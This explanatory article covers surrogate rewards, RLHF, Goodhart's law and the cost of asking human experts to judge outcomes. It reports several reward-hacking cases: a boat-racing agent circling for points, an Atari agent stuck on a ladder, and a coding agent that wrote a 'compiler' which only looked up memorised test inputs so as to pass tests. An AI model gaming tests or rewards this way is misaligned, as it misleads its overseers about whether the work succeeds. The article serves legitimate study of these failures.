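# Asking a human expert to judge outcomes instead of relying on a surrogate reward

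## What is a surrogate reward, and what does it mean to ask an expert instead?

A surrogate reward is a score that a learning system maximises in place of what the people responsible for it want. Designers use one because a computer needs a number to optimise, and the real aim, such as a patient recovering well or a convoy arriving intact, is seldom a number. The surrogate often tracks the aim closely enough to be useful, but when it does not, the system can score very well and still fail at the job. One remedy is to periodically show a human expert, such as a clinician or a military commander, what the system did and ask how good it was.

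### Policies, trajectories and rewards

Most research on this remedy belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and observes the next state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that learns to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks the action, such as "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise". At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many runs, training shifts the policy towards the actions that brought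 more reward.

A complete run, with all its states and actions in order, is a trajectory, written $\tau$. The rewards along a trajectory add up to its return:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

Here $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and the action at step $h$, $H$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Two runs of the same policy can produce different trajectories, so the usual measure of a policy $\pi$ is its expected return $J(\pi)$, the average return over the trajectories it produces. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that this formalism defines the best behaviour for a given reward but doesn't specify where the reward comes from.

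### The true objective and its stand-in

A surrogate reward, which many papers call a proxy reward, is a formula used in place of the true objective. The true objective is what the people responsible want and can judge when they see it, but have not fully written down. The reward for a thermostat is easy to write down. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, gives a harder example, a robot that has to carry a mug from one place to another. The designer wants the mug to arrive within a certain time and in one piece, with nothing else broken on the way. The formula might reward keeping a distance from other objects and subtract points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong spot.

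Better formulas help only up to a point. Rudner and Toner note that complex aims are hard to capture in simple equations, and a system may meet situations that its designer never foresaw. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to codify exactly. In that paper, the true reward ranks only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brought them about. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) instead assigns true reward to every step of the trajectory. This allows for people who care about means as well as ends, such as a clinician who objects to a treatment that happened to work but that no colleague would have risked.

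A surrogate can differ from the true reward and do no harm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a formal test for when the difference matters. Write $r$ for the true reward and $\hat{r}$ for the surrogate. Let $\pi^*_r$ be a policy that is best under the true reward, and $\pi^*_{\hat{r}}$ one that is best under the surrogate. The surrogate is misspecified when

$$J_r(\pi^*_{\hat{r}}) < J_r(\pi^*_r)$$

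Both sides measure return under the true reward, $r$, which represents what people really want. By that measure, the policy that is best for the surrogate does worse than the best policy available. Doubling every reward in the thermostat example would not change which policies are best, so the doubled reward would pass. The same reward formula can pass in one environment and fail in another, because the best policy depends on what the environment allows.

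The test ignores the size of the gap and applies only to policies that training has fully optimised. A surrogate that passes can still make training slow. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a paper on the policy-gradient methods common in language-model training, describes one way this happens. If the untrained policy produces a bad output more often than the best one, a middling surrogate reward for the bad output can hold the policy near it for a while.

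### The CoastRunners boat race

The standard illustration of misspecification comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Most people would say that the point of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

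The trained agent did not finish the race. It drove in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, repeatedly knocking over three targets and timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. This is reward hacking, which means gaining surrogate reward through behaviour that the true objective does not favour.

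The case fits the formal definition. OpenAI reports that the circling earned more points than anyone could earn by completing the course normally. So no policy of simply racing to the finish can maximize the score, and the policy that does must be a bad way to race. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, which is meant to make learning easier by rewarding steps toward a goal, and observes that this one changed the optimal policy.

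The agent's score was high, so the score alone would never have revealed the problem, but anyone watching the boat could see it at once. The post suggests that "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" might have prevented the circling, though it reports no test of this. The suggestion reflects an idea found throughout this subject, that people can often recognise good behaviour they could neither specify nor perform.

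### Scoring, comparing and correcting

A query is one request for the expert to judge what the system did. Each query takes some of the expert's time (the query cost), and a project can make only a limited number of them (the query budget). Queries commonly take three forms.

The expert can score each outcome. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which a judge might give the burning boat a 2 and a clean finish a 9. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) observes that a judgement on a single item has no reference point, so the expert has to keep the scale consistent and mean the same thing by a 6 on Friday as on Monday.

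The expert can instead compare two trajectories and choose the better one, usually with the option of calling them equal. Some systems also accept "I cannot compare these" and leave the pair out of the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning what they preferred. However, each answer provides little information because it is only a choice between two trajectories.

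To give a correction, the expert improves a flawed trajectory, perhaps by pushing a robot arm into the right position or naming the action the system should have taken. This requires knowing how to do better, whereas giving a score or a comparison requires only the ability to tell better from worse. For training, Metz and colleagues turn each correction into a comparison in which the corrected trajectory is preferred to the original. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) had already proposed interpreting corrections this way in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*.

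Corrections take more work than comparisons, and each one may reveal more about the reward. But a correction always pairs two trajectories with the same starting point, whereas a comparison can pair any two. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the set of all possible comparisons therefore narrows down the possible rewards strictly further than the set of all possible corrections, at least when the reward is a weighted sum of features of the trajectory. This result may not apply when an expert has time for only twenty answers.

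### From comparisons to a reward model

A list of choices is not yet something an agent can maximise. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the results of paired contests. It assigns every trajectory a score $R$ and gives the probability that the judge prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to trajectory $\tau_2$ as

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R(\tau_2) - R(\tau_1)}}$$

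The probability is one half when the scores are equal, and it approaches 1 as $\tau_1$'s score rises above the other. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings is used to predict who will win.

Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to find scores from the expert's known choices. Suppose that $A$ is a run in which the boat finishes the race and $B$ is a run in which it circles the lagoon, and that a freshly initialised model gives $A$ a score of 1 and $B$ a score of 3. The predicted probability that the expert prefers $A$ is $1/(1+e^{2})$, or about 0.12, but the expert does prefer $A$. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer, here $-\ln 0.12$, or about 2.1, and adjusts the model to reduce that penalty. Once the model scores $A$ at 3 and $B$ at 1, the probability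 is 0.88 and the penalty is about 0.13. Adding 100 to both scores would change neither the probability nor the penalty, as Lambert notes, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

In practice, a neural network computes a reward for each step from the state and the action, and a trajectory's score is the sum of these rewards. Training adjusts the network until the scores reproduce the expert's choices. The resulting reward model also scores trajectories the expert has never seen, so a few hundred answers can guide a system through millions of steps. The risk is that the scores for unseen trajectories are predictions, which can be wrong.

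### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Combining these pieces gives reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues define it as a variant of reinforcement learning that learns from human feedback instead of an engineered reward function, with a person defining and refining the objective during training. They trace the modern version to two groups who independently proposed learning from preferences between behaviours in 2011. The name RLHF came into use a decade later, with language models.

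The system that Christiano and colleagues built is a simple example of the loop. An agent controls a simulated robot or plays an Atari game, and a standard learning algorithm improves its policy against the current reward model. A second process picks pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and sends them to a person, who says which is better. A third refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. The three processes run at the same time, so the agent never waits for an answer. People judged less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment.

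Lambert describes three basic steps in RLHF for language models. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against that reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes imitating good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

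In this literature, the human who judges outcomes is often not an expert. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, gave them one or two sentences of instruction about each task, and got an answer every three to five seconds. In many other experiments, a simulated expert, which is a program with access to a hidden true reward, answers the queries instead of a human. This makes experiments cheap and exact, but it leaves out most of what makes real people difficult to learn from.

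### What to do with the answer

The most direct way to use an expert's answer is to treat it as the reward. The expert watches the agent and gives a number, and the agent learns from that number as it would from any other reward. Kaufmann and colleagues judge this usually impractical because the person would have to respond at least once per run, learning would stall while the system waited, and people find it hard to produce consistent numbers. For systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, an expert could not feasibly give this much feedback.

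RLHF uses answers as data for building a reward. The designer can fit a reward model from scratch, as above, or keep the hand-written surrogate and use the answers to correct it where it goes wrong. Either way, the agent still optimises a computed score. The reward model is also a surrogate, learned from examples instead of written by hand, and an agent can hack it as the boat hacked the game's points.

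An expert's answers can also be used to check whether the surrogate still tracks the goal, without training on them. One way is to show the expert a run that the surrogate ranks high and another that it ranks low, and see whether the expert agrees. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues sort their comparisons this way, separating the pairs on which the surrogate's ranking matches the human preference from the others, though they do it to decide where the reward needs correcting. For CoastRunners, a single pair would have been enough to show that something was wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because it covers only the kinds of behaviour in the pairs shown. Answers already used to train a reward model are also a poor test of it. Christiano and colleagues held back about 37 percent of the comparisons from each reward model they trained and used them for validation.

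In all these uses, the answer is evidence about the true objective, not the objective itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about written rewards. They imagine a designer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, without thinking of lava. If the robot treats the reward as a definition of the objective, it may drive straight into lava. If it treats the reward as evidence, it has to allow that the designer might have meant "avoid lava", since a reward that penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour on grass and dirt. Jeon and colleagues extend this reasoning to comparisons, corrections and even switching a robot off, because each of these choices makes some candidates for the true reward more plausible and others less.

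Experts also make mistakes, and even a correct judgment can leave the expert's reasons unclear. An expert who prefers the boat that finishes the race to the one that circles in flames may care about finishing, or about the fire, the collisions or the wrong-way driving. Asking the expert to compare a boat that finishes in flames with one that stays intact but never finishes would start to separate these reasons.

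## Why does optimising a surrogate go wrong, and why can occasional expert judgements help?

A system that picks whatever scores highest favours good outcomes, but also outcomes whose scores are too high. Economists met this problem before machine learning researchers did. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, trace the idea to a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics. Later writers turned the remark into Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it.

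### A search through 1,000 plans

Suppose a planning system has produced 1,000 plans. Each has a true value $V$, which an expert could judge, and a surrogate score $U = V + X$, where $X$ is the surrogate's error. $V$ and $X$ are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 2 percent of plans are then worth more than 2. The surrogate is right on average, because its errors average 0.

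How good is the best plan? Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average size of the largest of $n$ such draws:

$$(0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ this comes to 3.24, so the best plan has a true value of about 3.24. Surrogate scores spread more widely than true values, by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, because each score is the sum of two independent quantities, $V$ and $X$. The top surrogate score is therefore about $3.24 \times 1.41 = 4.58$. Since $V$ and $X$ have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of a score. The plan with the top score therefore has a true value of about 2.3, and its surrogate score is too high by about the same amount. The error averages zero over all the plans, but it is large and positive for the plan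 that the system would choose.

The surrogate is still useful here, because a true value of 2.3 is far better than that of a typical plan. But it ranks the top plans poorly. The correlation between surrogate score and true value is 0.71 across all 1,000 plans, but only about 0.3 within the top 1 percent. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law, in which harder selection keeps raising the true value while the surrogate gets worse at identifying the best of the selected plans.

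Suppose for now that an expert judges the surrogate's top ten plans without error. These plans have an average true value of about 1.87, and each plan's true value varies around the value its score predicts with a standard deviation of 0.71. The best of ten normal draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best plan has an expected true value of $1.87 + 1.54 \times 0.71 = 2.96$. The plans' predicted values also differ slightly, which raises the figure to about 3.0. Ten judgements therefore recover roughly three-quarters of what the system loses by trusting the surrogate's first choice. Without the surrogate, the expert would have to judge between 400 and 500 randomly chosen plans to find one as good.

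### When a few errors are enormous

That result depends on the errors being normally distributed. Some quantities, such as financial returns, have heavy tails, so extreme values occur far more often than in a normal distribution. The Cauchy distribution is an extreme case. If the errors in the example followed it, about one in 100 would exceed 32, whereas hardly any true value exceeds 4. The surrogate's top ten would then be roughly the plans with the ten largest errors, and their true values would be similar to those of ten plans picked at random.

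Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the cut-off for the surrogate score rises without limit, the average true value of the plans above it approaches the average for all plans. If the errors are instead light-tailed but still independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the plans above the cut-off grows without bound.

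A plan's high score can come from its value, from error in the surrogate, or from both. If the errors are normally distributed, a score of 4.58 is about 190 times as likely to come from a value of 2.29 and an error of 2.29 as from an average plan with an error of 4.58. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a high score is more likely to come from a single huge error, which any plan could have.

| Choice of plan | True value, normal errors | True value, Cauchy errors |
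|---|---|---|
| Top surrogate score | 2.3 | about 0 |
| Expert's pick from the surrogate's top ten | 3.0 | about 1.5 |
| Expert's pick from ten random plans | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Truly best of the 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the surrogate gives the expert almost no help, and going further down the same list would be a slow way to search. The ten judgements are more useful as evidence that the surrogate is broken. For example, all ten plans might send vehicles over a bridge that the scoring program treats as having unlimited capacity. Once the designers fix that, the system can search again. If only normally distributed errors remain, ten more judgements bring the choice back to about 3.0.

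It isn't obvious how often errors are this bad. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests that systems which change their own environment, such as recommendation algorithms, could produce heavy tails through feedback loops. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in reward models for language models. One model's scores for 16,000 generated texts were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors, though a sample of that size can miss rare extremes.

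Even light-tailed errors can make optimisation fail if they depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the surrogate is exactly right about plans worth more than 1 or less than −1. For the mediocre plans in between, its errors are normally distributed, average zero and are twice as spread out as the true values. The highest scores then go to mediocre plans with large positive errors. Among 1,000 such plans, the surrogate's top ten would almost always all be mediocre. An expert who judged only those ten would then find nothing worth more than 1, and would do better with ten plans picked at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a worse case, in which heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest where true value is lowest, so selecting for high surrogate scores drives true value towards its minimum.

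### Rewards that mix means with ends

Designers often create dependent errors by deliberately rewarding progress, as with the points for targets in CoastRunners. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small reward of this kind can ruin a policy.

The example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to move on succeeds at each step with a small probability $\epsilon$. It then reaches the instrumental goal, a means to an end, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay indefinitely or move to the terminal goal, which is what people want, and collect a large reward $M$ before returning to the common state. The best policy always tries to move on. The worst policy reaches the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average reward of −1 per step.

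With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average, 100 in the common state and one in each of the others. Always moving on earns $(100 - 1)/102$, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer, to encourage progress, gives the instrumental goal a surrogate reward of 5 instead of −1. Staying there then earns 5 surrogate points per step, while completing the cycle earns only $(100 + 5)/102$, or about 1.03. An agent that maximises the surrogate therefore stays there and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

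The designer's bonus looks modest beside the 100 for the real goal, but the agent can collect it at every step. Marklund and colleagues express the mistake as a mixture,

$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $V_*$ is the value function, which measures how much future reward a state promises under the best policy. For any fixed share $\beta$ above zero, however small, they prove that the surrogate leads to the worst policy once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. With the numbers above, $\beta = 0.03$ is enough.

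A surrogate learned from people can contain the same mistake. The usual way of fitting a reward model to comparisons assumes the judge adds up the rewards within each clip. But a person who sees a boat heading for the finish line will probably prefer that clip because of what comes next. Marklund and colleagues analyse a judge who counts the rewards in a clip plus the future value of its last state. If this judge compares single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the fitted reward equals the value function apart from a constant, so $\beta$ is 1. With longer clips, the fitted reward is a mixture of reward and value.

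This seems to have happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The recorded surrogate reward was high while the agent climbed.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward learned from their transcripts might credit each short success, but a cured patient would have no compulsions left to resist and so would earn no more reward. The policy that maximises this surrogate could then be to repeat the one-minute exercise forever. A clinician would have to read the whole course of treatment to see that the patient wasn't improving, because each session would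 look fine by itself. This is a good reason to ask experts to judge complete outcomes, so that they have to guess less about the future.

The theorem about small shares covers only the three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some promising but unrewarding state is easy to revisit. They leave a general proof for later work and concede that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their exact formula for the mixture.

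### Does a more capable agent do better or worse?

If the surrogate is wrong, an agent that is better at maximising it may do more harm. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of this idea in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine misspecified surrogates for four simulated tasks: traffic control, COVID policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000, but also tried longer training, finer control over actions and better observations. Researchers later reused some of the four tasks to test ways of repairing a reward.

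In five of the nine cases, stronger agents got less true reward, and in four of those the drop was sudden. The clearest example involves cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true objective was short commutes without harsh acceleration, but the surrogate used average speed instead of commute time. Small networks learned to let the self-driving car merge, which slowed the traffic a little, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but the average commute grew much longer because some passengers never arrived.

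Two of the five cases depend heavily on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, the surrogate measured the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a poorer patient. Larger networks lowered the risk but gave more insulin at a higher total cost, which many clinicians would call a success. In the COVID task, the larger network kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early, but lost true reward because early restrictions are unpopular.

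The traffic result is harder to dispute, and the sudden drops matter for anyone who plans to check a system only occasionally, because a good verdict on last month's policy may not hold for a slightly stronger one. Past correlation between the surrogate and true rewards is also limited reassurance, since Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the two were strongly and positively correlated across a policy's runs. When they trained the Riverraid agent for longer on a surrogate that gave too little weight to smooth flying, both rewards rose at first, and then the true reward fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar sequence in language models.

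These were small agents by today's standards, and newer evidence complicates the claim that capability makes things worse. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the same features, as real use would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up memorised test inputs. Stronger models showed smaller gaps between the two sets of tests, though none eliminated the gap. The gap was larger on bigger tasks, and longer search did not reliably close it.

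The two results can both be right. A stronger language model is better at working out what the user meant, which is how Zhao and colleagues explain the smaller gaps. The traffic agent had no description of the goal, so a bigger network could only make it better at raising average speed. Some of the gap in *SpecBench* may also reflect the difficulty of the tasks, since a weak model may fail the hidden tests without gaming anything.

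Training language models directly on a surrogate can still do damage. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted classic safety puzzles to text, with an observed reward and a hidden reward that also reflected safety. Reinforcement learning on the observed reward widened the gap between the two in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models settled early on strategies that earned high observed reward and did not discover the safer ones.

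### When the surrogate leaves something out

Some surrogates go wrong because they omit things that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and a robot whose surrogate includes only $J < L$ of them. The person's utility, their measure of true value, rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, and lowering any one attribute always frees resources for the others. The robot raises the surrogate as high as it can.

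Under these assumptions, if the robot's changes eventually settle, every attribute omitted from the surrogate reward ends up at its minimum. This is because whenever an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can lower it further to increase an attribute that the reward includes.

This need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. The main theorem establishes when it must be one. Its condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility at least $u$ is compact, which means closed and bounded.) Then for any level of utility, however low, the robot will end up below it if even one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every surrogate of the kind described, so choosing the $J$ attributes more carefully doesn't help. Conversely,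 without the condition, some surrogate and some route to its maximum avoid the guaranteed loss. The condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. Each further unit of a favoured attribute brings less benefit, and eventually less than is lost by reducing other attributes to get it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, with engagement and diversity in between. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the surrogate. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, and that the system raises each of the first two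 by one point a week:

| Week | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Surrogate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |

Optimising the incomplete surrogate works well for four weeks, but by the sixth week the whole gain is gone. Half a day later, diversity and well-being reach zero and true value is 14.1. The surrogate's own figures don't show the turning point. The loss stops at zero because the resource limit applies to the attributes' squares, so pushing an attribute below zero frees no more resources. The theorem describes worlds in which lowering an attribute always frees more.

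### How often must the human respond?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person inspect the world at regular intervals and choose whether to keep the surrogate, replace it or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing if the robot is wasteful, because a robot that destroys a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue can do harm in any interval, however short. The only safe choice is then to switch it off at once. They therefore assume the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from omitted attributes only as much as it needs to raise the included ones.

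Updating the surrogate can work if the robot is efficient. The sensitivity of an attribute is the extra utility it brings per unit of resource. If the surrogate contains the $J$ attributes with the highest current sensitivities, any efficient gain in the surrogate is also a gain in true value, provided the world stays close enough to where it was. In the recommender example, the lowest attributes have the highest sensitivity. At week 0 these are revenue and engagement, so the designers' surrogate is right for a while. At week 4 all four sensitivities are equal, and the system should stop.

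The required frequency follows from the size of the region in which the surrogate is reliable. If that region extends a distance $\rho$ around the current state, the robot moves at a speed of at most $v$ and the human responds every $\delta$ units of time, then improvement is certain when

$$v\,\delta < \rho$$

An expert needs to review a system twice as often if it works twice as fast. In the table, a monthly review would find the system at its peak, but a review every six weeks would find no benefit. If the system moved four points a week instead of one, it would peak after one week. An expert who reviewed the system at week 5 could still add diversity and well-being to the surrogate and let the system climb back towards 20. Real damage may be harder to undo, since people who have left a community don't always return.

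The interval also has to include delays that the model leaves out, since the human in the model sees the current state exactly. A decline in community well-being may take months to show. If the figure lags by two months, people who meet weekly to review it are in effect judging what the system did two months ago.

Peer reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), found a deeper difficulty. To choose the most sensitive attributes, the human has to know the true utility function and how the attributes trade off against one another. One reviewer pointed out that someone who knew the true utility could give it to the robot. The same reviewer noted that the paper shows regular updates are sufficient under its assumptions, but not that they are necessary. Another thought the results depended heavily on the requirement that utility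 rise with every attribute.

The objection about knowledge is serious, but it is weaker against an expert who judges outcomes. A commander who could never write down the relative worth of speed, fuel and safety may still see that this week's plans have become too risky. The commander is judging which attribute matters most near the current state, and can be right without a formula for every state. But the expert has to notice the attribute that is getting worse. If nobody on the platform's staff thinks about community well-being, meeting more often won't add it to the surrogate.

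The system also doesn't have to ask its questions on a fixed timetable. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) use the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Van Roy suggests that the genie could have checked, before doing much damage, whether the king meant food as well. An artificial system could likewise ask whenever its uncertainty about the reward creates a large risk.

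## When is an expert's judgement worth its cost?

A system that can question an expert at any time must decide when the answer is worth the expert's time. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a medical trial of two cheap treatments in which doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each additional patient. After 200 patients, the treatments look almost equally good. At some point another evaluation isn't worth £5,000, but ordinary reinforcement learning can't identify that point because it assumes the reward can be observed for free at every step.

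Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, which they first presented at a workshop in 2016, put a price on the reward. At each step the agent chooses an action and also whether to see the reward for it. Seeing it costs a fixed amount $c$, the query cost. Over $n$ rounds the agent tries to maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} (R_t - c\,Q_t)$$

where $R_t$ is the reward in round $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent asks and 0 if it doesn't. The reward counts even when the agent doesn't see it, just as a patient who gets worse is worse off whether or not a doctor checks.

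The formula subtracts the cost from the reward, so both must be in the same unit. In the medical trial, someone would have to decide how many recoveries £5,000 is worth.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose a clinic will treat 1,000 more patients, one at a time. The old treatment works for half of them. A new one works for either 70 or 30 percent, and the clinic thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the higher figure is right. The new treatment's expected success rate is $0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$, so without more information the clinic should stay with the old one.

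Now imagine an expert who knows which figure is right. There is a 30 percent chance that the answer will make the clinic switch, and switching would help another 20 in every 100 patients. The answer is therefore worth $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$ recoveries per patient on average, or 60 over all 1,000. The general formula for the value of information is

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[V_a \mid y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[V_a]$$

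Here $V_a$ is the total reward from option $a$ over the remaining rounds, and $y$ is the expert's answer. The first term is the agent's expected reward if it chooses after hearing the answer, and the second is its expected reward if it chooses now. An agent that asks can expect the first term minus $c$, so asking is better exactly when the value of information exceeds $c$. Krueger and colleagues give this rule for an ideal agent.

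The value of an expert's judgement depends on how many decisions remain. With 30 patients left, even a perfect answer would be worth 1.8 recoveries, less than a query cost of 2. An answer that can't change any decision is worth nothing, even if it reveals a lot about the reward.

For this reason an agent shouldn't ask about states that it can't avoid. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the opening position in chess, which occurs once in every game whatever the player does. Schulze and Evans built two small test environments around this idea. In Late Fork, the agent passes through a fixed series of states before choosing between two actions, and only the rewards at that choice are worth asking about. In Early Fork, the choice comes at the start and determines which rewards follow, so they are all worth asking about. Similarly, if every convoy leaves a depot by the same road, a commander's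 verdict on that road can't help anyone choose between the routes beyond it. The verdict would matter only if the convoy could be cancelled.

Krueger and colleagues also point out that the agent can learn how the environment moves from state to state without asking the expert. Sometimes it should explore first, and ask the expert only once it knows where its choices make a difference.

### Why one-step estimates stop too early

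Real experts seldom know a new treatment's success rate. A doctor can examine one patient and report whether the treatment worked, which is much weaker evidence. Suppose the clinic tries the new treatment once and the doctor reports a success. The chance that the treatment is the good one and succeeds is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, and the chance that it is the bad one and succeeds is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. The two possibilities are now equally likely, so the new treatment's expected success rate is 0.5, the same as the old one's. A failure would make the new treatment look even worse. The clinic has no reason to switch after either report, so the value of one answer is zero.

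Two answers are worth buying together even though one alone is not. Two successes in a row raise the new treatment's expected success rate to 0.58, and the chance of two successes is 0.21. The two answers are therefore worth $0.21 \times 0.08 = 0.017$ recoveries per patient, or about 17 over the remaining patients, and at $c = 2$ they cost 4. An agent that values one answer at a time misses this gain because it never buys the first.

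*Free Information Acquisition* (2023) explains that the marginal value of a small amount of information is almost always zero, because a weak signal seldom shifts beliefs far enough to affect a choice. Economists call this the Radner-Stiglitz result, after a 1984 paper. It means that information isn't worth buying below some minimum amount. Krueger and colleagues observe the same effect in their setting, where one more data point usually leaves the agent's favourite option unchanged.

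One-step estimates are still used and can be reasonable. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) values a question by the reward an assistant can expect if it acts as soon as the user replies. The question is worth asking only if this value is higher than that of acting immediately and letting the user correct the result. A one-step estimate makes sense when a single reply can settle the matter, such as which of two files the user meant. It would undervalue questions that help only in combination, which are common when the evidence is noisy.

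### Why optimism and Thompson sampling never ask

Most reinforcement learning algorithms don't calculate the value of information, because doing so is usually too hard. They explore using simpler rules, and the most successful of these fail when observing a reward has a cost.

One such rule is optimism. The agent assumes each uncertain action is as rewarding as it plausibly could be, and picks the one that then looks best. If the reward is lower than expected, the agent lowers its estimate and tries something else. Another rule is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one possible world at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and acts as if that world were real. Schulze and Evans explain that neither rule works here because both make the agent plan as though it already knew the rewards, so asking the expert about them looks like a waste. Drawing a different world later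 doesn't help Thompson sampling, because the agent treats the rewards in that world as known too.

Plain trial and error also fails. Taking an action and asking the expert about it always earns $c$ less than taking the same action without asking, so a learner that compares average results learns not to ask.

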